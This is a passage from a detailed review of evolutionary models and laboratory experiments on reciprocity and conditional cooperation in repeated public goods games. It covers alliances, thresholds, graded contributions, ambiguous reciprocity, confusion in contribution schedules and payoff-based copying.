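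Mistakes cannot explain why AoN did better in the study by Pinheiro and colleagues, because they work against AoN. At the study's error rate of 0.05, they disrupt larger groups more often. Random probabilities in the memory-one simulations have a similar effect, since a player that contributes with probability 0.95 after full cooperation defects after about one in 20 such rounds. Unlike an execution error, this tendency is part of the strategy, so imitators copy it and selection can remove it.

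The two studies also measure different things. Pinheiro and colleagues report which responses were most common at each group size, whereas Hilbe and colleagues report average payoffs. AoN can be the most common pattern in a group of ten even if the group often fails to cooperate. If all ten members use AoN and ε = 0.05, they contribute only 59 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier.

A direct test would hold r fixed and run the full set of yes-or-no strategies in groups of up to ten. Pinheiro and colleagues varied r separately only in groups of five. Until someone runs that test, the best-supported conclusion is that reciprocity can survive in groups of ten if cooperation becomes much more productive as groups grow. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that such an increase is realistic for many problems, such as managing common resources.

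### What could make reciprocity work in larger groups

Human groups do cooperate on a large scale, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that, besides repetition, they rely on alliances, incentives between pairs of members, or central institutions. All three require resources, so their evolution needs an explanation too.

#### Alliances

An alliance, in the 2014 paper by Hilbe and colleagues, is a set of k group members who agree to use the same zero-determinant strategy. Together they enforce a relation between their own average payoff and that of the outsiders, with the slope

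[s(n − 1) − (k − 1)]/(n − k).

When k = n − 1, the bracketed term is the same as in the calculation with one defector. Seven generous players in a group of eight are in effect already an alliance, but with s = 0.8 they are too lenient. Agreement helps because it lets them all move to a stricter slope together.

Larger alliances can also enforce payoff relations that no single player could. If allies make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, they can hold the outsiders' average payoff at any level between 0 and (r − 1)c. This requires half the group for r = 2 and two thirds for r = 3, however large the group is. A higher r makes control harder, although it makes cooperation more worthwhile. The allies control only the outsiders' average, so one of several outsiders can still gain by defecting at the expense of the other outsiders.

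Hilbe and colleagues simulated alliances in groups of seven with r = 3, where the outsiders used random memory-one strategies. Generous alliances that were large enough earned more than extortionate or pTFT alliances because they avoided long runs of retaliation. The study leaves open how alliances form and whether evolution would favour them.

#### Incentives aimed at individuals

Rewards and fines between pairs of members change the condition differently because they reach the free rider without affecting everyone else. In a group of eight with r = 2 and s = 0.8, a lone defector earns 1.20 per round instead of 1, so any fine or loss of private help above 0.20 per round removes its advantage. Without reciprocity, the fine would have to exceed 0.75, the full gain from defecting in a single round. In groups of 20, the two figures are 0.63 and 0.90, so reciprocity reduces the required fine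 by less as groups grow. Institutions that impose fines have the same effect, but the members have to fund them.

#### Assortment

Rare reciprocators spread more easily among defectors if they tend to meet each other. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) studied how this assortment affects repeated games between pairs. They allowed every strategy that a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of internal states) can carry out. Without assortment, populations kept cycling between cooperation and defection, and spent substantially more time in defection. Neutral mutants eventually spread by drift and undermined every equilibrium strategy. A little assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies.

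Assortment can also protect generous players in groups because it makes defectors meet other defectors more often. Suppose again that r = 2 and s = 0.8, and that each co-player of a rare defector is independently a defector with some probability. Generous players resist defectors if this probability is above about 7 per cent in groups of eight, or 16 per cent in groups of 20. The threshold never exceeds 1 − s, here 20 per cent, however large the group. ALLC players, who do not reciprocate, would need 43 per cent in groups of eight and 47 per cent in groups of 20. Between the two thresholds for a given group size, cooperators need both assortment and reciprocity to resist defectors.

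As with the invasion of defectors by reciprocators, the result depends on how groups form. Suppose instead that each rare defector is either alone in a group of generous players or in a group made up entirely of defectors. To resist invasion, generous players then need 16 per cent of the defectors to be in all-defector groups when n = 8, and 39 per cent when n = 20.

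## What changes when contributions and conditions are graded

In the models so far, reciprocators mostly share one rule, and they give either c or nothing. More flexible models let players differ in how much cooperation they require, or let them choose how much to give. Many of these models also change what players respond to, so they don't all describe direct reciprocity.

### Players with different thresholds

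Battu, Pammi and Srinivasan (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation with Heterogeneous Conditional Cooperators*, gave each of 100 players a personal threshold m. Players meet in pairs, and one of them can help the other at a cost of 0.1 for a benefit of 1. They don't know how their partner has behaved. They know only D, the number of donations in the whole population in the previous generation, and they help with probability

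1/(1 + exp(−α(D − m))).

The parameter α measures how strictly players follow their thresholds. After each generation, players copy each other's thresholds by pairwise comparison with selection strength β, and a tenth of them adopt random thresholds.

When α and β were both between about 0.1 and 2, more than 90 per cent of decisions were donations. When either was very high, donations fell to zero. Noise in decisions can restart cooperation. If nobody donated in the previous generation, a player with m = 1 still helps in about 38 per cent of decisions when α = 0.5, but in only about one in 22,000 when α = 10. Noise in copying slows the spread of stricter thresholds.

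However, these simulations only allowed thresholds from 1 to 95. When Battu and colleagues allowed thresholds up to 100, strict players took over and cooperation failed at every noise level. With a maximum of 95, no player can reliably defect while everyone else donates, because even the strictest player donates 92 per cent of the time when D = 100 and α = 0.5. The high donation rates therefore show that conditional players can coordinate with each other, but not that they can resist ALLD.

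Reciprocators in this model also gain nothing from meeting each other. Donors respond to the whole population, so everyone can expect the same amount of help, and whoever donates less earns more.

### Adding a few altruists

Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, studied a public goods game with all 100 players in one group, r = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Each generation lasts one round. Players again have personal thresholds and observe how many others contributed in the previous round, but now a fixed share are altruists, who always contribute and, in the main version, never copy anyone. The same β controls the noise in decisions and in copying. In each generation, 5 per cent of the conditional players change their threshold by a random amount, typically about five.

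Without altruists, contributions declined whatever their starting level. With β = 0.5, the population settled at about 65 per cent contributors when 20 per cent of the players were altruists, and at about 80 per cent when 30 per cent were. Without noise, only the altruists contributed. Contribution stayed high even when the altruists sometimes copied too. With 30 per cent altruists and β = 0.3, it fell only from 86 to 77 per cent when they copied half of the time.

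Battu and Rahwan explain that altruists prompt conditional players to contribute, while noise slows the spread of free riding. At β = 0.5, a contributor who compares payoffs with a defector switches to defecting with probability 0.56 rather than with certainty.

The effect looks smaller when compared with pure chance. At β = 0, everyone except the altruists contributes with probability one half, so 60 per cent of players contribute when 20 per cent are altruists, and 65 per cent contribute when 30 per cent are. Moderate noise therefore adds 5 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second.

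It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from conditional behaviour. Suppose that the only strategies are ALLC and ALLD, that nobody mutates, and that players follow the usual pairwise comparison rule, under which they sometimes copy someone who earned less. If a share A of the population always contributes and never switches, the share of contributors settles at

A/(1 − exp(−βc)),

or at 1 if this is larger than 1. With A = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the result is 90 per cent, although nobody responds to anyone else's contributions. Without noise, the formula gives A, as in the simulations. Stubborn contributors can thus raise contribution simply because others sometimes copy them. In the simulation with 30 per cent altruists, nearly 80 per cent of the players ended up with a threshold of zero, so most of those who contributed did so unconditionally.

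Battu and Rahwan acknowledge that their mechanism may need 20 or 30 per cent altruists and that the model does not explain how conditional cooperation evolves. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (Battu and Srinivasan, 2020) presents a related model in which players choose role models by prestige as well as payoff, which could offset the higher earnings of free riders.

### Negotiating before a single game

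Conditional players can also respond to what others intend to do. In Ohtsuki (2018), *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation*, groups negotiate before playing a single public goods game. Each player first announces an intention, which is to contribute with probability p. Players then revise their intentions one at a time in random order, and everyone sees each change. A player intends to contribute if at least k others do, where k ranges from 0 (ALLC) to n (ALLD). Once nobody wants to change, all players must act on their final intentions.

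This is conditional cooperation without direct reciprocity, because no earlier round affects anyone's payoff. Conditional players can also identify defectors before contributing, so they avoid the loss that reciprocators suffer in the first round of a repeated game.

Ohtsuki used the replicator equation for infinite populations and pairwise comparison for finite ones. In groups of three, with p between 0 and 1 and r high enough, an infinite population settles at a mixture of ALLC, ALLD and conditional cooperators with k = 1. For example, with r = 2 and p = 0.5, his payoffs imply that the three types earn the same when 51 per cent of the players are ALLD, 38 per cent are conditional and 11 per cent are ALLC. About a third of all players then contribute, and two thirds of the contributions come from conditional cooperators.

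The types can coexist because each has an advantage in some groups. ALLC players ensure that conditional players contribute, whereas conditional players on their own sometimes lead each other not to. Conditional players lose less to defectors because they never contribute alone.

In a finite population with rare mutation and very strong selection, ALLD would prevail all the time if ALLC were the only alternative. Adding the conditional strategies reduces ALLD's share to 37.5 per cent in large populations when r is high. Ohtsuki warns that this method can require unrealistically rare mutation, because a stable mixture of two strategies can last so long that new mutants would normally appear before either took over.

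The model assumes that players cannot lie. If defectors could promise to contribute and then break their word, they would exploit conditional players, so negotiation needs some way to enforce commitments.

### Threshold players on a lattice

Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, placed players on a square grid. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and contributes in a group only if at least k of the other four members are not unconditional defectors. Players thus respond to each other's strategies, not to past rounds. They copy neighbours by pairwise comparison, with β = 2 and payoffs summed over all five groups.

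With only ALLC and ALLD on the grid, contributors died out when r was 3.75 or lower. Conditional players survived at lower values, and the strictest type (k = 4) eliminated defectors even when r was barely above 1. These strict players contribute only to groups made up entirely of willing players. Where they border on defectors, they form a layer, giving the defectors nothing while still earning from the groups on the other side, and the defectors end up in shrinking pockets.

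At low r, defectors first eliminated the more tolerant types, and the strictest type then eliminated the defectors. At r = 4.5, all the conditional types and ALLC outlasted the defectors. Everyone then contributed, and the remaining strategies spread or declined by drift.

Szolnoki and Perc argue that the mechanism cannot work in a well-mixed population because strict players would almost always have a defector in their group. They would while defectors are common, but they would still never earn less than the defectors in their groups. Their payoffs against ALLD are the same as those of pTFT in an endless game, so in the worked example one strict player would have the same 2.2 per cent chance of taking over a population of defectors. Taking over is much easier on the grid, where copying between neighbours produces clusters of strict players.

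### Matching the amount that others give

If players can choose any amount between 0 and c, they can give what the others gave on average in the previous round. This is pTFT with amounts instead of probabilities. If five such players all give 1 until one gives nothing by mistake, the total stays at 4, as it does on average under pTFT, and everyone soon gives 0.8. Graded matching thus has the same expected loss as pTFT but removes the risk of complete collapse.

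Matching can also help reciprocators gain a foothold. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, argued that Boyd and Richerson's pessimistic conclusion about large groups changes significantly if players match their contributions to the group average. The barriers below illustrate when this helps. Each is the share of the population that reciprocators must exceed to spread among defectors, assuming a very large population, an average of 25 rounds and no mistakes.

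| Group size n | r | Strict threshold, M = n | Matching the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 81% | 86% |
| 20 | 12 | 71% | 40% |

Matching players reduce their contributions gradually instead of stopping at once, so they continue to benefit each other but also give more to defectors. The benefit outweighs what they lose to defectors when r/n is 0.6, as in the first and last rows, but not when r stays at 3 in groups of 20. Average payoffs are the same for yes-or-no pTFT, so the advantage comes from grading the response, whether by amount or by probability of giving.

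In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, Zhang and Perc (2016) let many such responses compete. Players observe the average contribution of the other group members. Each strategy specifies a contribution of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of three averages (0, 0.5 and 1) and interpolates linearly between them, which gives 27 possible strategies. Players start out expecting full contribution and adjust to each other until their contributions settle. They therefore respond to past rounds, but only the final contributions count towards payoffs.

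The population consists of 20 groups of 20 players. Players reproduce within their group in proportion to their payoffs, 1 per cent of them mutate, and 15 per cent move to another group. Each group also has a 20 per cent chance of entering a conflict. The group with the higher average contribution is more likely to win and replace the loser, and it is certain to win if its lead is more than 0.1.

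When the population started with random strategies, the average contribution fell from 0.5 to below 0.1 in 20 generations, then rose to about 0.8. A single strategy eventually made up about 90 per cent of the population. Its players give nothing if the others give 0.5 or less on average. Above that level, their contribution rises steadily with the average, reaching 1 when everyone else gives 1. The same strategy won when the population started with only free riders. When Zhang and Perc allowed only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero.

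Players who simply matched the average remained rare. Zhang and Perc explain that mutation keeps producing unconditional contributors, who lead matching players to contribute even in groups with free riders. For example, in a group with one unconditional contributor (ALLC), one free rider (ALLD) and 18 matching players, the matching players settle at contributing 0.5 each. If the 18 use the winning strategy instead, their contributions fall from 1 to 0.89, 0.71, 0.37 and then 0.

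The same steep response would make groups vulnerable to mistakes, which the model does not include. If everyone uses the winning strategy and one of the 20 members gives 0.9 instead of 1, the total shortfall doubles in every round, and after eight rounds nobody contributes. The study also cannot show whether repetition would have been enough without conflict, because the lowest conflict probability tested was 5 per cent.

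### How ambiguous reciprocity undermines cooperation

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) examined repeated interaction with and without competition between groups. Their model has 40 groups of 24 players, who play in pairs within their group. In each interaction, one player transfers any part of an endowment of 1 to the other, who then transfers something back from their own endowment. Both transfers double in value. Players choose an initial transfer and then respond only to their partner's most recent one, as in direct reciprocity. Strategies spread through reproduction within groups, where players with higher payoffs have an advantage.

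A straight line describes each player's response, from the amount given after receiving nothing to the amount given after receiving everything. Players who escalate give more than they received whenever possible, and two of them playing together end up giving everything. Those who de-escalate give less, and a pair of them ends up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than they received when the transfer was low and less when it was high, so they settle in between.

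When the model allowed only matching, escalating and de-escalating responses, cooperation evolved and lasted under many conditions. When it also allowed ambiguous reciprocity, escalating players often spread at first but never lasted. Extending the game from 100 to 1,000 interactions made little or no difference, and quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them still left cooperation very low.

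A simple calculation shows what goes wrong. Take players whose response runs from 0.3 to 1 and others whose response runs from 0.7 to 1. In a long game, both types give everything and earn 2 per interaction, so the population can drift from one to the other. Now a mutant appears that gives only 0.9 after receiving everything. Among players whose line starts at 0.3, it earns 1.93 and fails. Among players whose line starts at 0.7, the payoffs are:

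| | Against an escalating player | Against an ambiguous player |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating player (0.7 to 1) earns | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Ambiguous player (0.7 to 0.9) earns | 2.04 | 1.88 |

The ambiguous player earns more against either type, so it can take over even though the population becomes poorer. This happens because the escalating players respond too weakly. If the mutant withholds 0.1, they cut their own transfers by only 0.03, which lowers the mutant's payoff by 0.06, less than the 0.1 it kept. With doubled transfers, withholding raises the mutant's payoff whenever the left end of the residents' line is above 0.5.

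Players who de-escalate can then exploit the ambiguous players, who keep raising low transfers. A player whose line runs from 0 to 0.9 earns 1.94 against ambiguous players, who earn 1.88 among themselves. In the simulations, de-escalating players eventually displaced ambiguous players, and cooperation collapsed. Efferson and colleagues also found that selection often favours a degree of escalation very close to those that ambiguous players can invade, so a little drift is enough to make invasion possible.

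The process resembles the cycle from pTFT to ALLC to ALLD, since giving everything unconditionally is the extreme form of escalation. In the graded game, however, cooperation can become vulnerable before drift reaches ALLC, and the strategies that exploit it can be almost as cooperative as those they replace.

Execution errors can prevent such drift in yes-or-no games, but they did not prevent it here. When Efferson and colleagues let actual transfers vary randomly around the intended amounts, the results with ambiguous strategies barely changed.

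### Repetition and competition between groups

In a second set of simulations, neighbouring groups sometimes competed, and the group with more resources was more likely to win and replace the other. When players interacted only once, competition supported cooperation only if group resources strongly influenced who won, few players migrated, and they did so before the game. Players who migrated after the game took their gains with them, so cooperative groups lost part of their advantage before competing.

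Combining competition between groups with repeated interactions often produced high cooperation under conditions where neither worked alone, including high migration. Repetition made escalating reciprocity possible, and competition helped it withstand drift and ambiguous players, because groups that began to give less were more likely to lose. Small differences between groups were enough, accounting for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies.

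Players in these simulations also interacted once with members of other groups, using a separate strategy for those encounters. They typically evolved to escalate with members of their own group and de-escalate with outsiders. The combination depended much less on particular conditions than competition alone did, though it did not produce high cooperation in every setting.

### How far the challenge reaches yes-or-no games

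*Super-Additive Cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2022), a working-paper version of the study, explains that leaving out ambiguous reciprocity makes the graded game similar to a yes-or-no game, because pairs quickly end up giving everything or nothing and intermediate amounts hardly matter. The three-strategy chain of ALLD, pTFT and ALLC is similarly restricted. It contains no player who contributes slightly less often than pTFT, so its 70 per cent contribution rate cannot show that reciprocity would survive such mutants.

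Some yes-or-no models already include ambiguous players, though. In the (p, q) strategies of Tkadlec and colleagues, a player cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after a defection. These probabilities correspond to the right and left ends of the response line, and in a long game the equations for how often players cooperate are the same as those for how much they transfer. The successful reciprocators in that model have p = 1 and q up to 0.5, exactly the range that resists ambiguous players in the calculation above.

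These reciprocators outnumbered defectors when mutation was frequent enough, so repetition can support cooperation despite ambiguous strategies. Because the models also differ in many other ways, such as group structure, comparing them does not explain why their outcomes differ.

The results also depend on which strategies a model allows. Players in the model by Efferson and colleagues cannot respond to their own last move, which rules out strategies like AoN. The memory-one simulations by Hilbe and colleagues allowed this and included every degree of ambiguous response, yet AoN and cooperation did well in small groups. A player who defects slightly more often than the others gains little from AoN players, because they do not tolerate a single defection. A graded version of AoN would need a rule for deciding when contributions are similar enough to count as unanimous.

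Ambiguous reciprocity could be a bigger problem in larger groups. Suppose that everyone contributes fully and responds linearly to the others' average contribution. With r = 3, a member who permanently gives slightly less loses by it only if the amount members would give when the others give nothing is below 0.56 in groups of five, or below 0.11 in groups of 20. Much less upward drift in this amount is therefore enough to make full contribution vulnerable in the larger groups.

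## What people do in repeated public goods experiments

In the models, many players contribute only if others do, and players tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. Experiments have to test these two assumptions separately, because someone who contributes less after others cut back may still be following the same conditional rule or may have switched to a new one. Many experiments have studied conditional contribution, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. There is less evidence on whether players copy those who earn more.

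### Asking people for their whole rule

Someone who gives little in a repeated game may be a free rider or a conditional cooperator grouped with free riders, so contributions do not show which rule a person follows. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) therefore asked people to state their whole rule for a game played once. Groups had four members with 20 tokens each, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member (n = 4, r = 1.6).

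Participants first chose how much to contribute. They then filled in a contribution schedule, a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three group members. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, used the same method and explain that both answers matter because nobody knows in advance which one will count. One randomly chosen member of each group contributes according to their schedule, while the other three give the amount they first chose.

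People who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whatever the others contribute. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022), about a third of the participants did this. About half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others' average contribution was higher, and the rest fitted other patterns or none.

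Other laboratories have repeated the experiment many times. Thöni and Volk (2018) reviewed 17 public goods experiments with different group sizes and returns, and found a similar share of conditional cooperators in all of them. The original share of free riders may have been somewhat high, since Weber and colleagues expected only about 25 per cent, based on earlier work, when they planned their own study.

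Individuals are less consistent than these shares suggest. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022; published in *Economic Theory*, 2026), Baader, Gächter and colleagues had 138 online workers and 152 students play eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. Depending on the payoffs, between 27 and 48 per cent cooperated only if the first mover did. More than 70 per cent changed their planned responses at least once across the eight games. Participants were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more.

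Some people also change their strategy when the payoffs stay the same. Baader and colleagues cite an experiment that collected schedules three times over five months. Half of the participants chose the same strategy each time, and 71 per cent of those were conditional cooperators. In another experiment with five repetitions, only 37 per cent always chose the same strategy.

In the evolutionary models, payoffs influence strategies only through copying, but real people seem to consider payoffs when choosing a strategy. A higher r could therefore lead more people to reciprocate before anyone has copied anyone else.

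### Why contributions fall within a game

When people play repeatedly, contributions usually start at a moderate level and then decline. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) compared what people gave in a repeated game with what they believed others would give and how much they had said they would give at each level of others' contributions. They attributed the decline mainly to the fact that most people want to give somewhat less than the others do.

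Contributions decline even if conditional cooperators give only slightly less than the average of the others. The table shows what each conditional cooperator contributes in hypothetical groups of five. Everyone except free riders starts by contributing 1. Each conditional cooperator then gives a fixed percentage of what the other four gave on average in the previous round.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
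|---|---|---|---|
| Five who give 100% of the average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five who give 80% | 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Four who give 100%, one free rider | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Four who give 80%, one free rider | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

In the second row, contributions collapse although the group contains no free rider.

This decline differs from the stage of the evolutionary cycle in which defectors take over, although the two look similar. Everyone in the table follows the same rule in round 10 as in round 1, and only their contributions have changed. In the cycle, players change their rules by copying others, and they compare payoffs averaged over whole repeated games. The laboratory decline corresponds to what happens within a single game when pTFT players meet a defector. A takeover by ALLD starts in a population whose strategies have become unconditional, so that players no longer respond to defectors.

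*Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* reports an experiment in which conditional behaviour and the decline could be observed at the same time. Groups of four played four rounds of three minutes each, and players could add to their contribution one unit at a time while watching the others do the same. A "cycle" here is the time between one player's successive contributions, not an evolutionary cycle. During this time, a conditional cooperator waits for others to contribute too.

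To measure this waiting, the experimenters compared the actual order of contributions with thousands of random orders of the same contributions. They counted a play as conditionally cooperative if players waited longer than in 95 per cent of the random orders. Two members of each group had 15 units to spend and two had 5, so they analysed the pairs separately. The richer pair met the criterion in 21 per cent of plays and the poorer pair in 28 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

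These figures are lower than the half found in the schedule experiments, but they measure the share of plays in which waiting was statistically detectable within three minutes, rather than the share of people who are conditional cooperators. The method behind these figures has the advantage that players respond to real contributions. A schedule asks people directly how their contribution depends on others', which may suggest to them that it should.

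Average contributions fell from 70 per cent of the endowment in the first round to 47 per cent in the last, but conditional cooperation did not decline. Among the poorer members, six of the 18 groups met the criterion for it in the first round and six in the last. When players could not see each other's contributions until the end of the round, contributions fell further, from 62 to 33 per cent, and players gave nothing in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when they could.

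### Putting reciprocators together

If free riders cause conditional cooperators to contribute less, contributions should not decline in groups without free riders. Burlando and Guala tested this with 92 participants at the University of Trento. In a first session, participants filled in a contribution schedule, divided money between themselves and a partner, answered a questionnaire and played 20 rounds of a public goods game in random groups of four (r = 2). The game counted for 40 per cent of the classification and the other tasks for 20 per cent each. Burlando and Guala classified 32 participants as reciprocators, 29 as free riders and 17 as cooperators, and labelled the 14 who fitted no type "noisy".

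A week later, the participants played the same game again, most of them in groups of a single type. They did not know that the experimenters had sorted them. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Type | Random groups | Sorted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| Cooperators | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Noisy players | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Free riders | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Reciprocators gave almost everything until round 16. Sorting also reversed which type earned more. A player in this game loses half a token for each token contributed, so in random groups free riders would have earned about 3 tokens per round more than reciprocators with the same co-players. In sorted groups, the averages imply that reciprocators earned 38.7 tokens per round and free riders 22.3. The models depend on this advantage, which reciprocators have when they meet each other.

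The classification was based partly on how people played in the first session, so it may have picked out some people only because they had been in generous groups. But if it had picked out everyone for that reason, the new groups would have been little better than random ones, and their contributions would not have differed so much.

In the last three or four rounds, the reciprocators' contributions dropped to about 12 tokens. They had played the same number of rounds the week before and could see how many had passed. Burlando and Guala take the drop as a sign that many of them were acting out of self-interest or fear of exploitation, rather than pure altruism. One would also expect the drop from direct reciprocity in a game with a known end, a case the models exclude.

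Cooperation among reciprocators can also break down because they respond to a free rider in different ways. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* gives the example of three players who contribute 10, 10 and 0. In the next round, each of the two contributors could give 10 to reward the other, 0 to punish the free rider, or 5 to match the average of the other two players. If one gives 5 and the other gives 0, the one who gave 5 has again given more than another player, this time a fellow reciprocator, and may lose interest in cooperating.

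In one experiment, groups of four (r = 1.6) played under a contribution limit meant to help reciprocators coordinate. Nobody could give more than 10 points in the first round. The limit rose by 10 whenever everyone reached it, and otherwise fell to the lowest contribution. Over 20 rounds, players earned 2,643 points on average, compared with 2,274 in the ordinary game. They would have earned 2,000 if nobody had ever contributed. When the limit was only a recommendation, they earned 2,280. The binding limit also prevented anyone from losing much to a free rider early in the game, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from coordination alone.

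Grouping people closely together does not raise contributions if it does not sort them by type. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, arranged 24 players on networks that ranged from separate cliques to random connections. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions. They also planted artificial players that always gave everything or always gave nothing, and people generally responded as conditional cooperators would. A clique of randomly chosen people contains free riders as often as any other group of the same size, which may be why the cliques in this experiment did not contribute more.

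### Are conditional cooperators confused?

The most serious objection to the schedule experiments is that many participants may not understand the game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which have no welfare to care about. The participants fell into the same types as in games with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding. Katuščák and Miklánek note that about half of the players in such computer games look like conditional cooperators, the same share as in the original experiment.

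Katuščák and Miklánek then tried to separate the possible reasons for a rising schedule. Their participants filled in four schedules, each of which removed one more reason to respond to others:

- In the standard version, the other group members had chosen their own contributions.
- In the next version, the others' contributions came from people outside the group, so they no longer revealed anything about the members' intentions.
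- A computer then set the contributions at random, so there was no human behaviour to conform to.
- Finally, the schedule listed random numbers that had nothing to do with anyone's contribution.

Participants' schedules rose even in response to meaningless numbers, about two thirds as steeply as the standard schedules. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this part of the slope to confusion and anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. Dislike of unequal payoffs explained about a quarter of the slope and conformity about a tenth. Reciprocity, in the sense of rewarding good intentions, explained almost none of it. In a second test with different people in each version, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59 per cent of the slope, or 45 per cent among those who clearly understood the instructions.

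The result for reciprocity is less damaging to the evolutionary models than it sounds, because reciprocators in those models do not respond to intentions. People's response to meaningless numbers is a bigger problem, because it implies that schedules exaggerate how strongly people respond to each other.

Confusion could also explain why contributions decline. If people are unsure how to play at first, they may learn from their own earnings that contributing loses them money. This learning would be slow. In the worked example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), a player loses 0.4 by contributing but gains 0.6 whenever one more co-player contributes, so changes in what others contribute can easily hide this loss.

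Most experiments show participants both their own earnings and the contributions of others, which makes it hard to tell learning from reciprocity. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in a repeated game and concluded that learning matters more. Burton-Chellew and West reached the same conclusion in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, based on how quickly contributions fell in 237 published games.

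Other studies have tried to remove the confusion and see whether cooperation remains. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on contribution schedules, or on contributions and beliefs in a repeated game. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training than usual. Participants contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of types differed between the two conditions.

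Critics doubted that the training had worked. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that Wang and colleagues counted at most 4 per cent of participants as confused. In one of the two experiments, however, 74 per cent wrongly answered a question from the study by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a given round depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they cannot show that better training reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use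 it to explain cooperation.

Confusion probably accounts for a large part of the rising schedules, but the difference between playing with humans and with computers suggests that it does not explain them fully. The behavior of the sorted groups in Trento is harder to explain by confusion. Their reciprocators had already played 20 rounds, so learning should have lowered their contributions, yet they gave more than before. Many then cut back just before the end, when contributing could no longer influence the others. People who did not understand their incentives would have had no reason to cut back then.

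### Do people copy those who earn more?

The copying rule in the models has two parameters that experiments can estimate, the selection strength β and the mutation rate μ. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured both with 400 students in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a grid and chose either to cooperate with all of them or to defect against all of them, rather than playing a public goods game. Cooperating was equivalent to paying 10 cents per neighbour to give that neighbour 30 cents. After each of the 25 rounds, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

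Players were more likely to switch to a neighbour's action the more that neighbour had earned. With payoffs in euros, the pairwise comparison formula fitted best at β = 1.2. A defector earns 40 cents more than a cooperator with equally cooperative neighbours, so the cooperator would have a 62 per cent chance of switching. The table compares this with two of the models from earlier sections.

| | β | Chance that a cooperator copies a defector | Mutation rate μ |
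|---|---|---|---|
| Students on the grid | 1.2 per euro | 62% | about 0.5 |
| Worked chain for groups of five | 1 | 60% | close to 0 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues, three strategies in pairs | 10 | 99.9% | 0.025 to 0.06 for most cooperation |

The selection strength in the worked chain is therefore realistic for stakes of this size, but many other models assume far more reliable copying. Traulsen and colleagues also warn that results for weak selection, including the one-third law and its extension to groups, may not apply at the strength they measured.

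The mutation rate in the first row comes from situations in which players had nobody different to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched 25 per cent of the time. Someone who picks one of two actions at random switches only half the time, so these percentages correspond to a μ of about 0.5. The estimate for cooperators is uncertain because it rests on only 45 decisions, compared with 1,400 for defectors. At the start of the game, 38 per cent of decisions did not fit the rule of imitating the most successful neighbour, and the fitted curve falls to about 15 per cent by the last round.

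The usual formula also assumes that two players with equal payoffs are equally likely to copy each other. Traulsen and colleagues fitted cooperators and defectors separately and found that defectors were more reluctant to change. At equal payoffs, their equations give a cooperator a 66 per cent chance of switching and a defector a 48 per cent chance. If people copied whole strategies with this bias, reciprocators and unconditional contributors could still replace each other by drift, since both cooperate, but defectors would spread even without earning more.

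It is doubtful that the students were copying strategies at all. The analysis treats each action as a strategy, so it counts a conditional cooperator who defects after others defected as having changed strategy. The apparent mutations may also have been deliberate. A player in a group of defectors might cooperate to encourage the others to do the same, or might defect in a group of cooperators to exploit them. These players were not necessarily trying out new rules half the time, though a mutation rate of 0.5 would make play largely random in the models.

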